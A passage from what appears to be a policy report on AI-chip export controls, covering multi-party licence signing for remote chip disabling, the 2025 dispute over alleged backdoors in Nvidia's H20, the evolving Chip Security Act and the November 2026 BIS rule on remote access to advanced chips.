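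The opposite danger is a wrongly issued licence, which would require *k* stolen keys or corrupt signers. For illustration, the table assumes that each year, each party has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing and a 5% chance of losing control of its key, and that the three parties fail independently.

| Signatures required | Refusals that block a licence | Chance of a wrongful block | Chance of a wrongful licence |
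| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 1 of 3 | 3 | 0.01% | 14.3% |

Requiring all three signatures makes misuse very unlikely but nearly triples the risk of a hostile shutdown compared with a single issuer. A 2-of-3 scheme makes both risks lower than they are with a single issuer. Adding signers reduces them further, to about 0.1% each in a 3-of-5 scheme.

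Baker and colleagues sensibly recommend that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. Under an operating licence, however, enforcement means refusing to sign, which needs nobody's approval. A rule that every licence needs three signatures therefore gives each of the three signatories a kill switch, meaning a way to disable a chip remotely against its owner's wishes.

Designers could instead let chips run by default, so that anyone who wanted to shut them down would need several signatures on an order to stop. But an owner could disconnect the chip so that the order never arrived, and smugglers would be the most likely to do so. Licences that expire avoid this problem, so they appeal to people who want to enforce export controls.

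The benefit of sharing also depends on the signers being independent. If the three were Nvidia, the Commerce Department and an American laboratory, one act of Congress could bind them all, and the chance of a wrongful block would rise from 0.7% back to 5%, or to whatever the chance of such a law was. Signers in Washington, Brussels and Singapore would be harder to coerce together, but the United States might not accept a scheme under which Brussels and Singapore could license a chip that it wanted to stop. If it worried about smuggling, it would want its own veto, which buyers worried about the United States would not want it to have. O'Gara and colleagues leave multi-party licensing as a question for further research.

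### Does one key endanger every chip?

The most common objection to remote disabling is that it creates a single point of failure. Nvidia made a version of this argument in 2025 when it called kill switches a gift to hackers. The objection is partly right for operating licences, but the danger comes less from theft than from the people with legitimate authority over the licences.

A thief who copied the issuer's key could make licences for smuggled chips. This would defeat enforcement, but it wouldn't disable the hospital's chips, because the real issuer would still renew their licences. Sabotage would take more work. If chips rejected any licence with a lower serial number than the last one they had used, a thief with access to the hospital's server could load a licence with the highest possible number and a tiny allowance. The chip would then reject every genuine licence as out of date.

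A government that could compel the issuer could order it to stop signing licences, and the chips would stop working when their current licences expired. The government would not need the key or access to any server. This makes a licence more dangerous to owners than Nvidia's firmware signing key, since a harmful firmware update does nothing until someone installs it.

Losing the key could be even worse. If a fire or cyberattack destroyed the only copy, nobody could issue a valid licence for any chip with the matching public key in its unchangeable memory. Each of those chips would shut down when its current licence expired and stay off, unless the maker could bypass the check with new firmware. Under a 2-of-3 scheme, the issuer could still sign licences after losing any one key.

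Shared signing protects well against theft and accidents, and partly against compulsion if the signers answer to different governments. But it also has to cover firmware. If Nvidia alone can sign the firmware that checks the licences, it can sign a version that ignores the other parties or adds a condition of its own. Requiring several signatures on every firmware release would close this gap, but urgent security fixes would then have to wait for all the required signers.

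The other reply is to give up the power to disable chips and only monitor them. Fleet Intelligence is an example, and its records of overseas neoclouds' chips will support Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*. A thief who stole the keys to such a system could fake reports or read private ones, but couldn't stop a chip. If the system's servers failed, the hospital's model would keep reading scans.

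Visibility alone is slower than remote disabling. After finding a diverted chip, officials would have to use courts, inspectors or a refusal to sell more, and the chip could keep working for years. That delay seems acceptable for most smuggling. It is harder to accept for an AI training run that could do catastrophic harm within weeks, which is the kind of case some supporters of licences have in mind. The supplier could still refuse sales or support, but those measures take effect over months or years, which gives an owner time to go to court or find another supplier.

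### Representative Foster's plan for 2027

US Representative Bill Foster, who already supports location checks, says he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, and each chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect, Newsroom America reports. The Chip Security Act would let the authorities find a diverted chip but not disable it, according to Infobae, an Argentine news site. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach that act to the annual defence bill by early December 2026, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

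Foster told Reuters in 2025 that he would propose rules for tracking chips and for preventing them from starting up without a proper licence under export controls. He has designed chips himself and presumably understands that preventing startup is harder, because the block has to work even when the chip's owner is trying to break it, while a location check only has to detect that something is wrong.

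Nvidia's reported private admission to Foster concerned only tracking, so it is weak evidence of whether the company could build a secure licence. The company's public claims are also a poor guide. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) relays a Semafor report that Nvidia told congressional staff in 2025 that locating chips would require entirely new technology, and by that December the company was describing a tool that could do it. Foster also told *MIT Technology Review* that since the scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore customer of Nvidia under criminal investigation for suspected smuggling to China, support had grown among his colleagues for pressing companies to verify where chips are. But many members who want that may not want to require a licence to run the chips.

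The plan, as reported, leaves the most important choices open. A chip checked only at start-up or on connecting would keep running until someone restarted it, while a metered licence could stop it in the middle of a job. The reports don't say who would issue licences, how long they would last, or whether the rule would apply to chips already in use or to data centres inside the United States. If it did cover domestic data centres, American companies would depend on the issuer as much as the hospital would, and they would probably fight hard for long licences and more than one signature.

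## Did Nvidia's H20 chips contain a backdoor?

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator suggested that Nvidia could remotely disable its H20 chips, the company's chips for the Chinese market. The regulator suspected a backdoor, meaning a hidden means of access or control that a chip's owner has not agreed to. Its public statement contained no evidence that the H20 had one. Nvidia denied the claim, and nobody outside the company can fully check the denial.

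### The summons and the replies

Washington blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and agreed to allow them again in July. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced the change in Beijing, but Chinese officials were less enthusiastic. That month the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, warned the public that foreign manufacturers might have built backdoors into chips, devices and software and could use special signals to control them. Schneider and Zhang's *H20 Hate From Official China* dates the warning to 15 July, while Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) gives 21 July.

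On 31 July, about two weeks after Washington let H20 sales resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the chip and to submit supporting documents. A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs puts the largest likely fine for the company at 500,000 yuan, roughly $70,000. Nvidia had just ordered 300,000 H20s from TSMC, worth about $3.6 billion, according to Asia Times.

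When the CAC summoned Nvidia, it had not opened a formal cybersecurity review, which would have been a much greater threat to the company. The CAC opened one into Micron, the American memory maker, on 31 March 2023 and announced on 21 May that Micron had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's chips, and other companies became wary of buying them.

Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (Tang 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). The next day a commentator at the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published "How Can I Trust You, Nvidia?" Jiang (2025), in *'How can we trust you?'*, described the piece as a call on Nvidia to prove its products safe, and Arab News' *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China* reported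 that the commentator wanted "convincing security proofs".

Many foreign outlets treated the piece as a rebuke from the party leadership, but China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, pointed out that it never ran in the newspaper. A young editor, Meng Fanzhe, had posted it with a video on the paper's account on WeChat, China's main messaging app. Editors vet printed commentaries much more strictly, and readers take them as a guide to the leadership's views. A social media post could frighten Nvidia's customers without committing the leadership to the accusation.

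Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer denial on 5 August, according to *Nvidia Denies Chinese Allegations of 'Kill Switches' in AI Chips* (Sun, 2025). Within a week, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, published its own case against the H20.

### What had the American experts said?

The CAC gave two reasons for its suspicion, both from the United States. The first was that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking features, and lawmakers had indeed introduced the Chip Security Act that May. The second was that American AI experts had revealed something about Nvidia's technology, but translations differ on what. In Geopolitechs' version, Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies "are already mature". Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible 'Security Risks' of Exported H20 Chips*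 (2025) has the experts revealing that Nvidia's chips "have" such mature technologies. The difference matters because a company can have mature technology that it has never put into a product. The experts do not refer specifically to the H20 in either version.

The CAC named no expert. *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns* (Qian, 2025) mentions the CAC's accusation alongside a Reuters story from 5 May, *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). That story is a plausible origin of the accusation, though the CAC has not confirmed it. In it, Foster said that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's products, and independent technical experts agreed. But Reuters reported that the technology was not in broad use, and that stopping an unlicensed chip from starting up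 would be harder than tracking it. Foster spoke of starting talks with chip makers about how they might do this.

Other American experts had written in similar terms. In January 2024, CNAS wrote that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Intel already had many of the features that on-chip checks would need, but urged companies to build more. In June 2025, Grunewald and Fist recommended in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that chip designers add software for location checks. In *The H20 Problem*, the Institute for Progress asked the American government to encourage the industry to adopt such features. Those recommendations would make little sense if the features were already running.

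Remote shutdown was further from deployment. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), published two months after the summons, describes an earlier proposal by the same researchers to put an off-switch in firmware. They considered this the fastest way to deploy one because it would use security hardware that chips already have.

| Source | What already existed | What somebody still had to do |
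| --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS, January 2024 | Many of the security features that on-chip checks need | Build and harden more of them |
| Reuters, May 2025 | Much of the technology for tracking | Put it into broad use, and work out how to block start-up |
| Grunewald and Fist, June 2025 | Controlled chips whose location few could establish | Write software that proves a chip is outside China |
| *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, September 2025 | Security hardware inside the chip | Write and install firmware that works as an off-switch |

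The experts who can be identified said that engineers could build these functions, partly from existing components, but none of them said that the H20 contained a working one. The CAC may have relied on other experts or unpublished intelligence, but its public claim went further than these sources do.

American officials' limited knowledge of smuggling is also evidence against a tracking function. Tim Fist told Reuters that BIS had no idea which chips to investigate once they were overseas. He and Grunewald estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. If Nvidia's chips had been sending their locations to Washington, the range would presumably be much narrower. This isn't conclusive, because Nvidia could have kept such data to itself. It has no bearing on a shutdown function that nobody has used.

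### Reber's denial and the Clipper Chip

Reber wrote that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have" kill switches or backdoors. "Do not" answered the CAC, while "should not" was aimed at American policymakers who wanted Nvidia to add controls. He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer decides the buyer shouldn't be driving. Schneider and Zhang suggest that provoking this kind of statement may have been one of Beijing's aims, since a worried Nvidia would fight harder against tracking bills in Washington.

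His main historical example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency (NSA) promoted in 1993. The chip would encrypt people's communications strongly, but the government would be able to obtain the keys, an arrangement called key escrow. According to Nvidia, researchers found basic flaws that could let malicious people tamper with the system, the store of keys gave attackers a single valuable target, and the public trusted the product less because the government had access to it.

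Yuyuan Tantian also cited an American surveillance effort from 1992 as a reason to distrust the H20, according to Tech Edition (2025). Both sides could use this history because it shows that the American government has wanted access to other people's hardware, and that such access can go wrong.

The comparison with the Clipper chip is a good argument against requiring a kill switch, but it has little to do with whether the H20 had one. The US government announced Clipper openly, so researchers knew what to examine and customers knew what they were being asked to accept. The CAC suspected Nvidia of hiding a function. The potential harm is also different, since key escrow exposes private communications, while a kill switch shuts down machines.

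Reber also distinguished a hardware backdoor from optional software that the user controls, such as a feature for finding a lost phone. Nvidia has since made its Fleet Intelligence service compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States, so for them it is no longer optional software. The service isn't a backdoor or a kill switch, because it only reads data and customers know about it. But a Chinese official could reasonably ask what else might become compulsory.

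### Yuyuan Tantian's case

Yuyuan Tantian described ways to build a backdoor into the H20. Schneider and Zhang summarise two that involve hardware. One is to change the code that starts the chip, and the other is a remote shutdown linked to thresholds for physical conditions. For example, GPUs already slow down or switch off when they get too hot, to prevent damage. If someone could secretly lower that limit from, say, 90°C to 20°C, the chip would switch off in an ordinary room, and the function responsible would look like a safety feature.

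The account also warned that updates to CUDA could introduce hidden vulnerabilities. That is possible in principle, but it is also possible with updates from any chip maker that supplies closed software, including Huawei.

None of this is a finding about a real H20. Other Chinese commentators were equally speculative. Asia Times quotes the technology columnist Wang Xinxi, who wrote that Nvidia "may have already added" location tracking, and that a backdoor was technically possible because the chips have private areas of encrypted data. Press coverage of the dispute does not mention any laboratory that examined an H20 and published its results.

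### Why a denial is hard to check

The H20 is a cut-down version of the H100, so its main firmware is also closed. Passing attestation would not show that the firmware is harmless. Reber listed independent validation as one feature of good security but named nobody who had validated the H20's firmware.

The CAC's suspicion that the H20 can report its location is easier to test than its suspicion that the chip can be shut down remotely. A chip that reports its location has to send data out of the building. A Chinese cloud company with thousands of H20s could record all the traffic leaving its data centre for several months and look for messages it can't explain. The report might be hidden inside ordinary encrypted traffic, such as a request for an update, but the company could block that too and see what stopped working. A shutdown function can stay inactive for years until the right command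 arrives, so there may be nothing to record.

A search that finds nothing should still change people's minds somewhat. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the H20 has a hidden function, and that her team would find it 60% of the time if it existed. If the team finds nothing, the chance falls to:

0.1 × 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) = 4.3%

A failed search by a second, equally skilled and fully independent team would reduce it to 1.7%. If the second team used the same tools, it would probably miss the same things, and the figure would stay close to 4.3%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a few failed searches cannot prove the denial true.

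Nvidia's denial would be much easier to disprove than to prove. A researcher could publish a command that shuts down H20s from several sellers, and other laboratories could repeat the test. If the kill switch were in the firmware, Nvidia's signature on the file would strengthen the case, because only Nvidia or somebody with its key could have signed it.

To support its denial of a backdoor, Nvidia would have to let outside auditors read the H20's firmware source code and confirm that it produces the files customers install. Even if the auditors found no backdoor, their review would not cover the chip's circuits or the next firmware update.

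Nvidia has good reasons to refuse to show Chinese reviewers its source code. The code contains trade secrets, and reviewers who found an accidental vulnerability could keep it secret for their own hackers to use. The US government might also forbid the disclosure. A panel of auditors from several countries, with each component shown to only some of them, would reduce these risks, but each government would then have to rely partly on the others' auditors. It isn't publicly known what documents, if any, Nvidia gave the CAC.

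### The trackers in the boxes

On 13 August 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips. Schneider and Zhang took this as a sign that China's security agencies had been "onto something". The report showed that American officials were willing to track hardware without telling the buyer, but the trackers were separate devices hidden in the shipments, so it did not show that Nvidia's chips had a tracking function.

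The U.S. trackers travelled with servers from Dell and Super Micro that contained Nvidia and AMD chips. Some were the size of a smartphone and others much smaller, according to Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025). In one 2024 case, people found large trackers on the boxes of Dell servers and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers themselves, The American Bazaar reports. BIS was probably responsible, perhaps with Homeland Security Investigations or the FBI. Reuters' sources said officials used the trackers only in selected shipments under investigation, according to The Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025).

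The evidence for the trackers comes from anonymous sources, and The Decoder's *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers in shipments* noted that the government had not officially confirmed their use. The evidence is still fairly strong, because five other people in the server supply chain told Reuters that they knew of the practice.

A hidden tracker can't slow or stop a chip, and a buyer who searches the server can remove it. If anything, the use of trackers is weak evidence against the CAC's suspicion, because an agency that could get location data from the chips themselves would have less reason to hide phone-sized trackers in the packaging. Investigators might still want a tracker to provide evidence for a court or to avoid revealing a secret function in the chips.

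### Pressure on Chinese buyers

While the argument continued, Beijing began to act on its doubts. Officials sent notices over several weeks discouraging companies from using the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The guidance was strongest for government and national security work, by either state enterprises or private companies. A data centre operator told the *Financial Times* that it had become "politically incorrect" to buy H20s when a domestic chip was available.

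The distrust carried over to the more powerful H200, which Washington agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell in return for 25% of the revenue. According to Wang and Delach's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, the conditions that followed in January required an outside laboratory to test the chips' capabilities and limited Nvidia's sales to China to half the number it sold to American customers. The laboratory's test was meant to check performance, so a Chinese buyer could not have learned from it whether the chips had hidden functions.

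Beijing authorised Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to buy 400,000 H200s, while other companies waited for permission. The H200 does about as many operations per second as the H100, so these chips would have added almost half the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026. But the three companies did not immediately place orders. In February the State Department slowed the process by pressing for tighter rules and a security review. Alibaba meanwhile went ahead with its own AI chip, the Zhenwu 810E.

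According to Eastland, Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by late 2026. It told investors so on its latest earnings call, and told them to expect no revenue from China, although it had $2.4 billion in revenue there from less advanced chips in the three months to October. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, before the H20 ban, Nvidia's revenue from China was $17 billion, an average of more than $4 billion a quarter. The backdoor dispute explains only part of that fall. Washington also banned the H20, attached conditions to the H200 and then delayed its licences, and Chinese companies had their own reasons to wait.

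### Security fear or industrial policy?

Chinese security officials had reason for concern. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location checks on advanced chips, and a bill to require them was already before Congress. Officials who feared that the next Nvidia chip would have such a function could not easily tell whether the current one did. The notices to companies also fit this concern, because they were strictest where a shutdown or leak would do the most harm to the state.

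Other actions don't fit a concern about backdoors well. Yuyuan Tantian complained that the H20 was too weak to train models with a trillion parameters and that it wasted energy, with an efficiency of 0.37 trillion operations per second per watt, against 0.5 to 1.0 for other advanced GPUs. Those may be good reasons to buy a different chip, but they have nothing to do with backdoors. Beijing also considered requiring companies to buy a quota of domestic chips with every H200 order. Buying Huawei chips would help Huawei and give the buyer a fallback, but it wouldn't make the Nvidia chips any safer.

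The approval of 400,000 H200s is harder to reconcile with a serious fear of sabotage. Officials probably would not have let three of the country's largest technology companies install so many chips if they had believed Washington could switch them off. They may have judged the risk acceptable for consumer services but not for the army, which would be sensible.

China's push for domestic chips was under way before the summons. The brokerage Bernstein forecast that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market would fall from 66% in 2024 to 54% in 2025, according to Sun. In late August, the Chinese chip designer Cambricon reported revenue growth of more than 4,000%, according to ETO's *NVIDIA's H20s under scrutiny* (2025), and most of that growth must have come before the CAC acted. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* argues that Washington's hope of keeping China dependent on American technology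 clashed with Beijing's drive for self-reliance. American officials made the clash worse by saying publicly that H20 sales could hold back Huawei.

Schneider and Zhang think the campaign must have had approval from above any one ministry, but that each ministry wanted something different from it. The security agencies distrust foreign technology, the industrial ministries wanted customers for Huawei and perhaps lower prices from Nvidia, and the diplomats did not want to give up anything in return for an American concession. This seems more convincing than either explanation alone.

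Fear of dependence is part of both motives. Wang and Delach found that Chinese commentators kept returning to the April ban, which suddenly left companies that had built on the H20 exposed. The *Economic Daily*, a state newspaper, argued that temporarily loosening the restrictions could not repair the trust that Washington's policy changes had damaged. An audit that found no backdoor in the H20 would not have answered that complaint, because Washington did not need access to the chips to stop their sale.

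## What may the United States government require of exported chips?

The Chinese regulator suspected the H20 partly because American lawmakers wanted tracking features in exported chips. Their bill, the Chip Security Act, is now close to becoming law. By 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, but they had not published the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it.

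The government has other ways to regulate exported chips. In November the Commerce Department limited who may use them remotely, and older laws on exports and national emergencies may allow controls that the government has not yet tried.

### How the Chip Security Act changed

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in May 2025. The original text would have required, within 180 days, a location check on every covered chip before it could go abroad. Companies with export licences would also have had to report any credible information that a chip had moved, changed hands or been tampered with.

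A second round of requirements could have gone much further. The Commerce Department would have had a year to study additional mechanisms, including "workload verification" (checks on what a chip is computing) and ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The text did not mention kill switches, but a remote shutdown would be one way to modify a chip's functionality. If the department judged a mechanism appropriate, it would have had to require it within two years.

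In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0. The bill was partly a response to a report by a House committee on China, which concluded that DeepSeek developed its model on restricted Nvidia chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The Justice Department had also just charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China.

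Huizenga offered a much longer version in June 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It no longer requires a location check, gives Commerce a year instead of 180 days, and omits the studies of workloads and modified functionality. It also adds a clause about kill switches.

By November the Senate's defence bill contained the Chip Security Act and two related measures, though the Trump administration had not endorsed any of them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, approved them on 3 December, Eastland reports. People familiar with the talks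 told her that the bills had undergone "minimal changes", but did not say which version of the Chip Security Act the negotiators had started from. The June amendment is therefore a useful guide to the final act, but its exact wording may change.

### What exporters would have to do

The June amendment would require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether a chip has gone illegally to a country under an American arms embargo, or to any other country the Commerce Secretary names. It lists several acceptable kinds:

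- **Audits.** Somebody periodically inspects or counts the chips at the approved site.
- **Company confirmations.** An American company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable periodically confirms that it can account for all the chips. The amendment calls this an attestation, but it is a statement by a company, not a signed report from a chip. The company must keep continuous, secure control of how the chips are run, repaired and disposed of.
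- **Ping-based location verification.** A trusted server times a chip's reply to limit how far away it can be.
- **Other methods.** Commerce may accept anything that shows "with significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip.

The ministry from the earlier example could keep its data centre offline and let an inspector count its chips. The newspaper might not notice any change if its neocloud belonged to an American company that could confirm where its chips were. A Malaysian neocloud could do the same only if Commerce judged it reliable.

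Chip owners might not get to choose the method, however. The Secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies, based on national security, foreign policy and the risk of diversion. Commerce might accept a yearly count from a hospital in one country and demand daily pings from a hospital in another.

The requirement covers data centre accelerators but not gaming GPUs, ordinary processors or network switches. It doesn't apply to TSMC or other manufacturers that only make chips to someone else's design. It also excludes chips inside the United States, so the checks would miss most of the world's AI computing power.

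The duty applies when a company exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A foreign hospital would therefore have nothing to do if it kept using its chips in the same way. If it sold them to a clinic across town, the duty could apply, because American export law counts a change of user or use within one country as a transfer.

The table applies the amendment's deadlines to an invented signing date of 20 December 2026.

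| Step | Deadline | Latest date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commerce tells Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose | 210 days | 18 July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes regulations | 270 days | 16 September 2027 |
| Commerce issues the final rule and the requirement begins | 1 year | 20 December 2027 |
| Commerce completes its first study of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | 20 December 2028 |
| Commerce completes the last of three further yearly studies | 5 years | 20 December 2031 |

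After each study, Commerce would have up to two years to require stronger mechanisms, so new requirements could arrive as late as December 2033. At recent growth rates, newer chips would provide most of the world's AI computing power within a year of the first requirement taking effect, which makes the delay before it less important.

A company that broke the rules would violate the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main American law on commercial exports with possible military uses. The law's criminal penalties go up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation.

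### The waiver

After consulting the departments of State, Defense and Energy, the Secretary could waive the requirements only if the mechanisms unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security. Foreign chips outside the rules would also have to be available in large enough volume to cause problems that the government's other export powers could not solve. The Secretary would then have to give Congress 30 days' notice, with detailed figures.

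Those conditions would be hard to meet today, because Huawei, the only large supplier outside the American system, makes too few chips. A Secretary who disliked the act would find it easier to choose undemanding mechanisms. The amendment ties the first requirement to what Commerce recommends and to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the act becomes law. A department that wanted to please exporters could therefore accept a yearly count almost everywhere.

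### A government record of every exported chip

The amendment would let the Secretary keep a record of covered chips, including each chip's location and current end user. The 2025 bill contained the same power, but would have required the information only from companies with export licences or similar approvals. The June version extends that duty to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips. Commerce could therefore ask the hospital's reseller or the neocloud's security company for the information.

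The CAIS Action Fund says in *The Chip Security Act* that the act does not permit government surveillance. The June text does not require a live feed to the government, but the Secretary could build the record without any sign of smuggling, and could verify the ownership and location of chips abroad in whatever way seemed appropriate.

The June amendment also lowered the threshold for reporting a problem. The 2025 bill required a licence holder to report credible information that something was wrong. The amendment allowed Commerce to require a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. Broken chips and bad network connections could therefore lead to reports about owners who had done nothing wrong.

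These powers are optional, and the record might never be complete. An owner would still have trouble finding out what it contained, because the amendment applies the 2018 law's confidentiality rules.

### Does the act forbid kill switches?

The CAIS Action Fund says that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The June amendment says, "Nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary to" do several things, including require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or one that would "meaningfully undermine" its cybersecurity.

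The clause is a rule for interpreting the act. It means that the act does not order the Secretary to require a kill switch, but it does not forbid the Secretary from requiring one. Similarly, a hospital manager who writes that nothing in a memo directs nurses to work at weekends has not banned weekend work.

The clause would still rule out a possible reading of the act. Without it, somebody might argue that a chip isn't secure against smuggling unless Commerce can turn it off, and that the act therefore obliges Commerce to require an off-switch.

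The clause's effect on the later, optional requirements is less clear. Commerce "may" require stronger mechanisms after its studies, and a power that the Secretary is free to use is not a direction. A future Secretary could therefore claim that the clause leaves room for a remote slowdown. Nvidia could reply that the studies are meant to improve smuggling detection and compliance with export law, and that Congress would hardly have singled out kill switches if it had wanted Commerce to impose them. Nvidia's argument seems stronger, but it relies on inference, which an actual ban would make unnecessary.

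A second clause preserves any other enforcement power the government has under the 2018 law or elsewhere. Commerce can already attach conditions to an export licence, and CNAS proposed in 2024 that an operating licence for the chip could be tied to such conditions. If Commerce already has the authority to do that, the June amendment would not remove it.

An effective prohibition would also have to cover the Secretary's other powers. It could read: "The Secretary may not require a mechanism that can disable or slow a covered product, whether under this section or as a condition of any export licence." Even that would restrain only the Commerce Department. Nvidia could still choose to add a shutdown function, and a later Congress could repeal the ban. Representative Foster's plan for compulsory operating licences would not conflict with the June wording.

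The CAIS Action Fund was quoting an earlier version, which said the act could not be construed "as requiring" such mechanisms, but that wording doesn't ban them either. The group also says the act bans backdoors and spyware. The June text doesn't mention them, though its cybersecurity wording would cover some of them.

An owner who thought Commerce had misread the clause would have limited recourse in court, because the amendment applies a section of the 2018 law that exempts Commerce's decisions from most ordinary court review. The owner could still argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but those cases are harder to win.

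### The industry's objections and Nvidia's own order

The Semiconductor Industry Association claims that the tracking mandates might be infeasible. The CAIS Action Fund reports that trade associations also wanted the technology validated "at a global deployment scale" before the act took effect. The Fund calls this a Catch-22, since the associations oppose the deployment that would provide the evidence. It adds that Nvidia itself had described software-based location checks as "technically feasible to develop".

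Foster says Nvidia privately told him the same, according to Newsroom America. Even if that is accurate, a skilled smuggler might still be able to fool a check that Nvidia builds.

A simpler weakness in the claim of infeasibility is that the June amendment does not require pings. An inspector can count chips without new technology. The associations complained that many data centres have no outside network connection, but audits would work there too. Their concerns about cost and competitiveness are more serious, although the amendment asks Commerce to recommend where it could relax export controls for chips with approved mechanisms.

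On 30 November 2026, three days before chief executive Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee, Nvidia introduced a requirement that neoclouds outside the United States use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits.

The order shows that Nvidia considers some form of verification practical for many customers, but it is not evidence that location checks can defeat smugglers.

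Nvidia's order came without the waiver, comment period or limits on government demands that a law can include. The company has not disclosed how it will enforce the order or what would happen to a neocloud that refuses, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The obvious penalty would be to stop selling to the neocloud.

### The November rule on remote access

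Checking where a chip is doesn't reveal who uses it. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule about the users. BIS (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy at the White House. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), interprets this wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

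The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China. BIS sets the threshold at a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. A chip's TPP is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.

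An H100 can do about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Roughly 760 H100s reach the threshold. Suppose the newspaper's neocloud in Kuala Lumpur rents 800 of its 10,000 H100s to a game studio whose parent company is in Shanghai. Those chips have a combined TPP of about 12.6 million, so the neocloud needs a licence, even though they are only 8% of its H100s.

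According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre that starts serving such customers must get authorisation for the change of use, even if its chips arrived years ago. A data centre that was already serving them before the rule has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. The only general exception is for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, and the supplier must report that use to BIS.

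Chip sellers must also check their customers more closely. WilmerHale explains that if a foreign data centre can't or won't provide enough information about its users, the seller is presumed to know of a violation. The neocloud therefore has a strong reason to ask all its tenants who owns them, and the newspaper would have to answer even if it had no connection with China.

The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS thinks smuggling through them is more likely. Recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The Chip Security Act's company confirmations would give American operators a similar advantage. Both measures make it easier for a country to get computing power from an American cloud company than to own chips itself. A country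 that did so would depend on that company as well as on Nvidia.

Nobody has tested the legal basis of the rule in court. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was not subject to its export regulations, because the provider doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology. WilmerHale notes that BIS had also supported a bill, which has not become law, to give it authority to regulate such services. Nvidia says it is implementing the rule worldwide but wants Congress to authorise the rule. The remote-access provisions of the AI Overwatch Act might provide that authorisation if they stay in the defence bill.

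### What could a president order Nvidia to do?

Neither the Chip Security Act nor the remote-access rule directly addresses orders to withhold updates, end technical support or change a chip's firmware. Older laws give the government more authority to order the withholding of updates and support than to order firmware changes.

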